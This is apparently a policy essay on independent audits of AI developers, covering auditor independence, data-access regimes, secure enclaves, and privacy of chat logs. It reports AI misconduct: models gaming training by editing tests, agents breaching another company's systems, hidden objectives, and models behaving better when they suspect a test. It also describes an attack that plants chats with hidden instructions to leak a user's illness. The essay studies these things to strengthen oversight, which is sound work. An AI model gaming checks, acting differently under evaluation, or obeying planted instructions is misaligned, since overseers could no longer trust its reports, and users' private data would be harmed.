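According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the dbGaP application, which anyone with the right kind of job may submit, so they have to negotiate with the company they want to examine.

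A developer that chooses its own auditors gains from doing so even if every auditor is honest, because auditors have different strengths. A developer with a problem in its training data could hire a team that specialises in testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and the team might write an accurate report that doesn't cover the problem. The auditor also knows the developer will decide whether to hire it again.

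AEF-1 is an attempt to strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, developed the standard to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. An evaluator that objects to a restrictive contract on its own may lose the work to a competitor. If a shared standard leads competitors to object too, the developer has fewer alternatives. However, developers don't have to hire an evaluator that follows the standard unless a law or an important customer requires it.

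Accreditation would add a check on auditors' competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties, so that a team qualified to test cybersecurity could not present itself as an expert on training data. They also want standard terms of engagement, to make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. An accreditor could punish misconduct by withdrawing an auditor's status, which would be a serious penalty if developers could hire only accredited firms.

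An auditor that owns shares in a developer loses money when it reports a serious flaw, and one that owns shares in a rival may profit from the same report. US securities rules prohibit accounting firms from investing in the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would affect many former employees of AI companies, who are among the people best qualified to audit the industry but often still own shares in those companies.

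It would be harder to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. If that continues for five years, the firm must give up the audit. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so even a firm that audited most of them could exceed 15%. With six equally large clients, for example, it would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other income, perhaps from governments, insurers or smaller AI companies.

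Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a separate body would use to hire auditors. Unlike a cap on fees, this would also keep developers from choosing their own auditors.

An auditor who expects to join a developer next year may not want to embarrass it now, and cooling-off periods are meant to reduce this conflict of interest. US law makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company that has hired its chief executive or finance chief from the firm's audit team. In AI, a year may span several generations of models, so even a short wait before a developer's former employee could become an auditor would make their inside knowledge less sensitive, but also less useful to the audit. Long cooling-off periods could therefore leave a new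 profession short of people who understand the systems.

### Why a test of permitted purpose suits audits badly

According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, data access committees mainly ask whether the proposed use is permitted, whether the researcher is qualified, and whether the project has the necessary approvals. An AI enclave could copy the checks on qualifications and approvals fairly easily. The check on use causes problems because it depends on someone having already set fair limits.

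In genomics, the limits on data use come from the people in the dataset, who agreed to them before anyone knew who would apply for access, and the committee protects those people by enforcing the limits. An AI developer would probably write the limits on the use of its own internal logs. It could permit "research on model safety" and then argue that an investigation into whether it had misled a regulator was not research. A committee could apply that rule fairly and still reach the result the developer wanted.

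Under the dbGaP procedure, applicants are also expected to know their question in advance, but auditors often find theirs during the audit. An auditor checking how a developer filtered its training data might notice that test results from one week are missing and want to see the messages that staff exchanged that week. Under dbGaP's rules this would be a new use, so the auditor would have to submit a new request, explain the suspicion and wait for a decision. If the developer ran the committee, it would learn about the suspicion before the auditor could investigate. Publishing research statements would have a similar effect, although it is good practice in genomics, where participants deserve to know who is using their data and for what.

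There is a reasonable case for some limits. Logs contain private conversations, and an auditor with unlimited access might read far more of them than the audit requires. Developers would also be right to object if an auditor who came to examine safety testing began collecting details of an unreleased product. The audit's scope should therefore identify the claims being examined and allow access to any record relevant to them, without requiring the auditor to list every search beforehand. Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes about relevance. Some drug companies already leave decisions on trial data to independent panels.

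### Article 40: a regulator decides

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, a public authority vets outsiders and then orders a company to give them data. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

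Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the work. They must show that they need the data they are requesting and can keep it secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, or the measures platforms take against them. If the coordinator is satisfied, it grants the applicants vetted researcher status for that project and sends the platform a formal request for the data.

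The Commission adopted detailed rules, known as a delegated act, in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October 2025. Together with the Act itself, they set out the following procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply through the EU's online portal | Researcher | No deadline |
| Decide whether to request the data from the platform | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days |
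| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days after receiving it |
| Accept or reject the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Provide the data | Platform | A reasonable period, which the coordinator sets |

Researchers may also apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the platform's country makes the final decision.

The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or suggest other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then decides. If the two still disagree, the delegated act provides for mediation. A platform therefore cannot reject researchers because it dislikes them or their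 question, whereas an AI developer choosing its own auditor can.

The procedure is slow. A researcher who applied on the day the rules took effect could have waited until late February 2026 for the coordinator's decision, and the platform's own deadlines would have begun only after that. An auditor looking into a recent AI incident would need a much faster process.

Early enforcement has dealt with a simpler part of Article 40, which lets researchers study a platform's public data without being vetted by a coordinator. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases show that the Commission is willing to act, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. They are weaker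 evidence about vetted access, because companies have more reason to resist requests for internal records.

Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers may study a large platform, but the platform chooses its own auditor. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the law at least once a year. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the firm from selling the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

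OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the size threshold for these rules. But the Act covers the risks of a service that people in the EU use, and it is unclear whether a coordinator could demand training data or the logs of a model that the developer uses only internally. Commercial audit firms would also not qualify as vetted researchers. A law for AI audits could keep Article 40's division of powers, in which a regulator decides who receives the data and the company may object to how it provides them. It would have to admit professional auditors and cover systems used only internally.

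## Working inside the enclave: what an auditor could find out

What an auditor can find out from a developer's data depends on how much access they have to individual records. Some enclaves let approved people read the records. Others run a user's program on the data and return only the results, which protects the records better but rules out some kinds of investigation.

### Counting, classifying and reading

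Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 95% on a public mathematics test. The score means less if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. To check, an auditor could have a program compare each question with every training document and return the number of matches. The auditor would not need to see any of the documents, but a program that looks for exact wording would miss translated or paraphrased questions.

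Other questions require a judgement about every record. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score by cheating, for example by editing the tests that its code is supposed to pass. An auditor who wanted to know how often a developer's training had rewarded this might have to assess millions of transcripts. A classifier, most likely another AI model with written instructions, could label them all and return a rate.

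The auditor would then need to know how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose cheating occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000, and the classifier catches 90% of cases but also flags 1% of honest transcripts. Out of a million transcripts, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so the flagged rate would be about 100 times the true rate. Somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts to correct for this, so even a question about rates usually requires some access to raw records.

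Investigating an incident takes much more reading. To explain why an AI agent broke into another company's computers, an investigator has to follow what the agent did, what it wrote in its reasoning and what instructions it had received. Each finding suggests where to look next, so nobody can write the whole analysis in advance. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

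Auditing training data can also require this kind of exploration. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that checking whether a dataset contains a particular item could help identify copyright violations. They think such checks are probably not enough to search broadly for harmful content, since the auditor does not know in advance what to look up.

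### Evidence that access matters

One way to test whether deeper access helps auditors is to train a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenge others to uncover it, as researchers did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) found the objective. A team that could only send prompts and receive replies through the API, as customers do, did not.

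The game's result supports giving auditors more than API access, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful team had both. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that access to training data helps. In its small experiments, screening the data picked up planted examples that questioning the finished model usually missed.

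Testing a model from outside is also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly identify situations as possible tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which removing mentions of a possible test from the model's written reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such mentions lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An API customer could not run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

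A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written output. Apollo Research cites an analysis in which Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases with its Mythos Preview model, and open suspicion in only 0.8%. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but these results support its argument. They also make deployment logs more valuable, since logs show how a model behaved when doing work for real users.

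Goyal and colleagues studied access more systematically, measuring how an auditor's accuracy changed with three resources: access to a model's internals, data and computing power. By "data" they mean the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, or the transcripts those queries produce, not the model's training data. The study therefore does not measure what an auditor gains from seeing training data or logs, though the researchers suggest that others could extend the method to both.

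In each of three tasks, a small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. It received the information available at a given level of access and learned to predict the correct answer, which the researchers already knew. The lowest level provided only the model's output. Higher levels added numerical scores for possible outputs, then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations. The researchers trained the probe 64 times for every combination of access, queries and probe size to separate real effects from chance.

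| Task | Models audited | Most useful resource | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power | More queries cut the average error by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was large enough; more access cut it by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | AUROC of 0.50 from the prediction alone; the raw score added 0.08, and the hidden layers together about 0.11 |
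| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24–72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

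In the fairness task, the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs, so making more queries helps more than looking inside the model. The manipulation task is closer to auditing a developer that cannot be trusted. The researchers chose plausible false responses, and a probe that used only the model's predictions did not improve with any number of queries. In the lie-detection task, a probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. A probe with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

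Auditors and developers can use these results to negotiate access. A developer that refuses to expose its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but more queries would not help an auditor who suspects false answers. How well one kind of access can replace another also varies between models. When only the text of the reply was available, lie detection scores ranged from 0.78 on a Mistral model to 0.91 on a Google model.

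With the most data and access, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 on new types, and extra training examples often made them slightly worse on the new types. A classifier run over logs could likewise work well on known forms of cheating but miss a form that nobody has described yet. The study was also limited because two of its three tasks used tiny models and the third relied mostly on models instructed to lie. A real auditor would not have the correct answers to train a probe on, either.

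### Sending code to medical records

Remote execution is an arrangement in which the outsider sends code to the data and receives only approved results. OpenSAFELY uses it for the records of English family doctors. Even with the names removed, as OpenSAFELY explains, someone who could browse the records might find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for details that are already public. Researchers therefore work without seeing the records:

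1. The researcher receives dummy data, which has the same structure as the patient records but invented contents.
2. The researcher writes code to select patients and analyse their records, and tests it on the dummy data until it runs to the end without errors. Anyone can do this before applying for access.
3. NHS England, which is responsible for the data, must approve the project. The researcher can then submit the code through a website.
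4. The system runs the code on the real records, where they are stored.
5. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in a secure area and asks to release some of them.
6. At least two trained checkers review each file and approve it, reject it or ask for changes. They finish most requests in under seven days.

Writing an analysis without seeing the records works well in medicine partly because so much of the information is in standard codes. OpenSAFELY's data includes coded diagnoses, medicines and measurements but no free text, according to *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*. A researcher who knows the code for diabetes and the column that contains it can write a correct analysis.

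An AI developer's logs consist largely of free text. From invented transcripts, an auditor could learn where a user's message begins and how the system records an agent's actions, which is enough to write a program that counts those actions. But the auditor would not learn the many ways a real agent might cheat. An auditor who wrote a classifier for cheating from invented examples would be guessing what to look for, and would not see the classifier's mistakes unless the developer released some real transcripts.

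### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has adapted remote execution for AI audits. Its 2023 proposal, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, starts with logs of the public's use of a model and compares several ways to study them. Working at the data holder's office allows a wide range of questions but is slow and expensive. A custom API is cheaper to use at scale, but auditors can ask only the questions its designers anticipated. OpenMined's PySyft software instead lets the auditor write almost any program using mock data and submit it to the AI developer for approval.

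In an early pilot, researchers studied whether the French video platform Dailymotion's algorithm gave sexually suggestive videos extra exposure. Dailymotion uploaded data on which videos it had recommended, supplied mock data, and approved both the question and the code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. It also notes that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, the system's owner could refuse any question. A company could therefore approve only questions with reassuring answers.

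Another pilot examined training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. The collection also included a private set from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Many documents in that set were about three common biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones. An outside evaluator had to find out whether the collection contained such material without reading the documents, using a search method that ranks them by how distinctive a word is within each one.

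OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* reports that search accuracy varied by term. A search for "subtilis", part of the name of a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. A search for "RSV", the abbreviation of a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of its results were relevant. For "influenza", the figures were 57% and 21%. This accuracy is enough to establish that the material was present, but not to estimate how much there was.

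The researchers could calculate these figures only because they already knew which documents were relevant. A real auditor would not know this, so OpenMined recommends measuring a search method's accuracy on other data before using it remotely. EleutherAI also inspected the results before it released a summary to the evaluator. That was a sensible precaution in a cooperative demonstration, but a developer under investigation could use the same step to see or withhold the auditor's findings. OpenMined left for future work how to prove that the program had run on the promised data.

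### Trusted execution environments

With ordinary remote execution, the auditor has to trust the data holder's statement that the right program ran, but a trusted execution environment can prove it. Engineers often call this chip feature a secure enclave, but it is different from a biomedical data enclave.

The proof, called attestation, depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When the environment starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with the key. The auditor and the developer can each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. If the two match, they encrypt their material so that only this environment can open it.

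*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around this feature. The auditor loads a set of test questions and a program for scoring the answers, and the developer loads the model. The environment runs the test and signs a certificate that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. The certificate goes into a public log. If the developer later serves the model from a similar environment, customers can check that they are using the version the auditor tested.

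Protection made the prototype slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors and produced about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU) without the protection. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment and $0.12 on the GPU. At those prices, processing a 1% sample of the 2.5 billion daily prompts to ChatGPT in July 2025 would cost about $1.5 million per day of logs in the protected environment and $30,000 on the GPU, assuming about 1,000 tokens for each prompt and its answer. Both estimates are probably too high, because models usually process input faster than they generate output, but the difference in cost shows why auditors would want protected GPUs.

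Newer GPUs have built-in protection. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished system using them might cost about five times as much as an unprotected one. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, cite a performance loss of less than 5% for the chips themselves. Their own test, which OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, used one of these GPUs on Microsoft's cloud.

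The institute wanted to test an Anthropic model without revealing its questions to the company, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. Both organisations inspected mock versions of the material, then reviewed and approved the test program. The protected environment then received the model and the questions, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher who had started the test, and shut down.

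The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. But the test was tiny. GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and the secret material was five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster of GPUs, the timing of messages between the chips might leak secrets. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a protected test, but it gave little evidence about whether they could search a developer's logs this way.

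### What attestation leaves unproven

Attestation does not cover where the data came from, so a developer could delete the most embarrassing transcripts, load the rest and still receive a valid certificate. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs and substituted models among the features future systems might add.

Cryptographic proofs have a similar gap. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a model produced an answer correctly but, as *ZKPROV* (2025) notes, not which dataset the developer trained it on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

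One partial solution is to tie the data to the finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method for this called ZkAudit. The developer commits to a training dataset and a set of weights, so that it cannot change either later, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the data, and each result comes with a proof that the developer ran the calculation correctly. The developer could not substitute a cleaned-up dataset and still prove that it produced the model's weights.

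Such proofs are much harder to produce for training than for a single answer, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires far more computing. The method would also do little for logs. A model's weights depend on its training data but not on whether the developer kept records of what the model did, so an auditor needs other ways to find missing logs.

The hardware can also fail. SecurityWeek reports an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory. The attack can extract the keys used for attestation, including keys that would let someone run an AI program without the protection it appears to have. It requires physical access to the machine, so it is harder for a remote hacker than for a developer who keeps the machine in its own data centre.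 This is a good reason to have someone else host the machine.

Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several companies, so that people who distrust one can rely on another. But the secret data would then have to enter every system, and a flaw in any of them could expose it.

### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

Biomedical researchers seldom need to hide their questions from the data holder. A hospital gains nothing by changing its old records after reading a researcher's code, and openness helps other scientists find mistakes. OpenSAFELY logs every job publicly and requires researchers to publish their code within 12 months of running it on the records.

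An AI developer could use the same information to pass the audit. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some cars recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked properly during the test and less well on the road. They suggest that Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer would not need to detect the test automatically, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout.

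Evaluators already worry about exposing their questions. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model through OpenAI's systems, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Some developers promise not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators receive this promise or could check that the developer honours it.

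They describe the difficulty as mutual privacy, where each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The auditor needs the model or its data, while the developer needs assurance that the auditor is not stealing secrets or exceeding the agreed limits. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch everything the auditor does. OpenMined's original design requires the developer to read and approve all the audit code. In the test with Anthropic, the institute could keep its questions secret but not its code. OpenMined has since worked on keeping the code private as well.

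How much secrecy an auditor needs depends on whether the developer can still change what the auditor is examining. If a developer learns the questions in a test, it can train the model to answer them. It cannot edit logs it has already handed over, but if it knows what the auditor is searching for, it could still remove related records from the next delivery, prepare staff for interviews, or choose which words to avoid in future. Securing the records before the auditor reveals any questions would therefore prevent much, but not all, of the harm.

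A neutral reviewer could read the auditor's code and tell the developer only whether it complies with the agreement. The developer would have to give up some control and trust the reviewer's judgement. Alternatively, limiting what the code can send out would give the developer less need to read it. A program that may return only "yes" or "no" cannot copy a training dataset out of the enclave. Even 1,000 such answers contain no more than 125 bytes, about as much as a sentence of text. A few well-chosen answers could still reveal a trade secret, such as whether the developer trained its model on a competitor's outputs, so the two sides would also have to agree on which subjects are off limits.

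An AI model inside the protected environment could extend this approach to questions that require reading. It could read private transcripts and return only a category or a rate. The developer and the auditor would not see each other's material or the model's notes. The developer would want to inspect the model first to check that it would not leak secrets, but a developer with its own copy could practise wording its records to mislead the model. The auditor would therefore need to choose from several models at the last moment, or have people check some of the results.

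One reasonable objection to so much secrecy is that an auditor's work is harder to judge if nobody can see how it was done. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could inspect the methods, and that auditors could publish more when the subject is less sensitive. Another objection is that auditors lose help from developers, who know their own systems best. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead provide more information about the model, even if auditors then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows.

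An auditor could get much of this help by first asking the developer's engineers how the logs work. The auditor could then search the logs privately, obtain copies of any suspicious records, and only then ask the engineers to explain them.

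## Protecting the people in the records: consent, de-identification and output checks

An auditor who searches a developer's logs will see records of people who don't know about the audit. Biomedical data holders usually protect the people in their records with consent, de-identification and checks on results. Consent and de-identification are hard to apply to chat logs, and checks on results tend to hide the rare events that auditors often look for.

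### Consent and its substitutes

Everyone in the All of Us programme is a volunteer who gave informed consent, as Georgia Tech's *US Health Disparities Browser* explains, and the programme does not enrol prisoners or people who cannot consent. Volunteers can usually withdraw from a cohort study later, but the study cannot take back results already published.

Chatbot users have made no such choice about auditors. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that summarises how people use its chatbot Claude, relies on a privacy policy that lets the company analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). That wording covers statistics more clearly than it covers an outsider reading someone's messages. Developers can ask for more specific permission when they deal with people directly. Anthropic, for example, lets participants in its research interviews make choices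 about sharing their answers with outside researchers or journalists. People whose writing was scraped have even less say than chatbot users, because the developer usually has no contact with them. Much of what they wrote is also about other people.

Biomedicine does not always ask for consent either. OpenSAFELY analyses the records of patients who never volunteered for a study, so it is a closer parallel to chat logs than a cohort of volunteers is. The privacy campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should leave out anyone who does not want their records used. An opt-out like this would bias audits, because people who use a chatbot to write malware would be among the first to opt out, and the remaining logs would make misuse look rarer than it is. The bias would be smaller if users could opt out of having a person read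 their chats but software could still count those chats.

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has another legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses the options for research in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The table shows how the main legal bases apply to AI audits.

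| Legal basis | What it requires | Use in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person agrees freely and can withdraw | Works for interviews and volunteers; impractical for scraped text |
| Legal obligation | An EU or national law requires the organisation to use the data | Strong if European law required the audit; a law in Illinois would not count |
| Public interest | An EU or national law sets a task in the public interest, which a private body may carry out | Suits a public institute, or an auditor whose work the law covers |
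| Legitimate interest | The benefit outweighs the effect on the people in the data | Available without a new law, but someone must weigh each case |

Some data, such as details of a person's health, religion, politics or sex life, needs further justification. Chat logs contain many such details. An organisation can use them if the person has explicitly consented, if the person has plainly made them public, or if a law that provides safeguards allows it. A blogger who writes about their own depression may have made it public, but a user who mentions it to a chatbot has not. A law is probably the most realistic basis for using logs, so an audit that a developer arranges voluntarily may be harder to justify legally than one that European law requires.

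An audit that counted as scientific research would have more freedom under the GDPR, which presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose of the data and lets researchers refuse to delete a person's data if deletion would seriously impair the study. The EDPB lists six signs of genuine research, including independence, openness to criticism and the aim of adding to general knowledge. A published study of how often chatbots mislead their users would probably qualify, while a confidential check on whether a developer followed its own policy might not. Even research may need a new legal basis if the organisation first collected the data with consent, according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research*, a law firm's summary. A user who agreed to let a developer train on their chats may therefore not have agreed to let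 outsiders study them.

### What de-identified data still reveals

De-identified records contain details that together can identify someone, such as their age, home area and the date of a hospital visit. In a Guardian investigation published in March 2026, a reporter found a UK Biobank volunteer's hospital diagnoses in a de-identified file using only a month and year of birth and one major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank's chief executive replied that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The volunteer had given the reporter these details, but a relative or colleague might also know them.

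Publishing only averages does not always protect the people in the records. At hundreds of thousands of points in the genome, people commonly have one of two variants. A study of a disease might publish only how common each variant is among its patients. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone who already has a person's genetic data can use such averages to test whether that person was in the group.

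At each point, their method calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the share of variant A in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its share in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is its share in the group. D is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. Suppose the person has two copies of A, so Y is 1, and A makes up 50% of the variants in the reference population and 50.2% in the group. D is then 0.5 − 0.498, or 0.002. One difference that small could easily be chance, but a consistent tilt across 500,000 points is very unlikely to be.

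In laboratory tests, the method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. Anyone who used it to place a person in a group of patients would learn that the person had the disease. NIH responded in 2008 by moving such statistics behind controlled access. It made most of them public again in 2018, after concluding that the benefits outweighed the risk.

Gymrek and colleagues recovered people's names from DNA in 2013. Men usually inherit both their Y chromosome and their surname from their father, so the researchers looked up Y-chromosome markers from supposedly anonymous genomes in public genealogy databases, where hobbyists list the same markers next to their surnames. They combined the likely surnames with other public information, such as birth records, and identified about 50 people, according to *The 10th Oxbridge varsity medical ethics debate*. *Aftermath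 of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* reports that the method could expose the surnames of 10–14% of white men in the United States. A man could be at risk because a distant cousin had joined a genealogy site, even if he had never used one. Removing the markers was the only edit to the data holder's files that could have prevented this.

### Whether anyone can de-identify a chat

Free text is harder to de-identify than a table, because no column marks the identifying details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, tested how well AI agents can identify people from what they write. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers chose 33 interviews in which scientists had discussed their past research, and gave summaries of them to an agent that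 could search the web. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain. An earlier researcher had identified six of 24.

Scientists are easy to find because they publish their work. A larger test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. These people had not tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who had. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying thousands of people is affordable.

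Many people use the same chatbot account for their work, health and family problems. A question about a recipe will not identify anyone, but a few months of messages from one account may reveal more than an interview would.

A second EDPB draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), sets out three tests of whether data is anonymous. No record should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match a record with information held elsewhere, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Almost every long conversation is unique and so fails the first test. A failed test calls for further analysis and does not settle whether the data is anonymous, but the findings on AI agents suggest that many conversations would also fail the second. The EDPB expects such agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper. It also says that a contract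 forbidding re-identification can only supplement technical protection.

Developers and auditors should assume that a conversation is still personal data after the names are removed. Heavier editing would damage the evidence, because an auditor judging whether a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice may need the user's age, illnesses and medicines, which are also the details most likely to identify the user. It makes more sense to remove direct identifiers, leave the rest intact and rely on the enclave to control who reads it. A US court accepted more risk when it ordered OpenAI to give de-identified chat logs to the news publishers suing it.

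### Summaries that replace the conversations

Clio avoids showing conversations to people at all. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
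5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes clusters that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio categorized almost 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. They found no private information in the final descriptions from 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam in a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

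In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them, and the researchers received descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and says errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare a category with the conversations in it. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

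Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also reports that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will usually find one, however minor, and its descriptions tend to make minor problems sound worse. Anthropic advises against using these descriptions to measure how common a harm is. The tool is therefore more useful to an auditor for deciding where to look than for proving what happened, and researchers in the pilot could not read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster.

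Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA*, attacking a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker who knows someone's age, gender and one symptom can plant 49 chats that resemble the one this person probably had and contain hidden instructions to reveal the person's illness. If Clio groups the real chat with them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio describes it. In tests on invented medical chats, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

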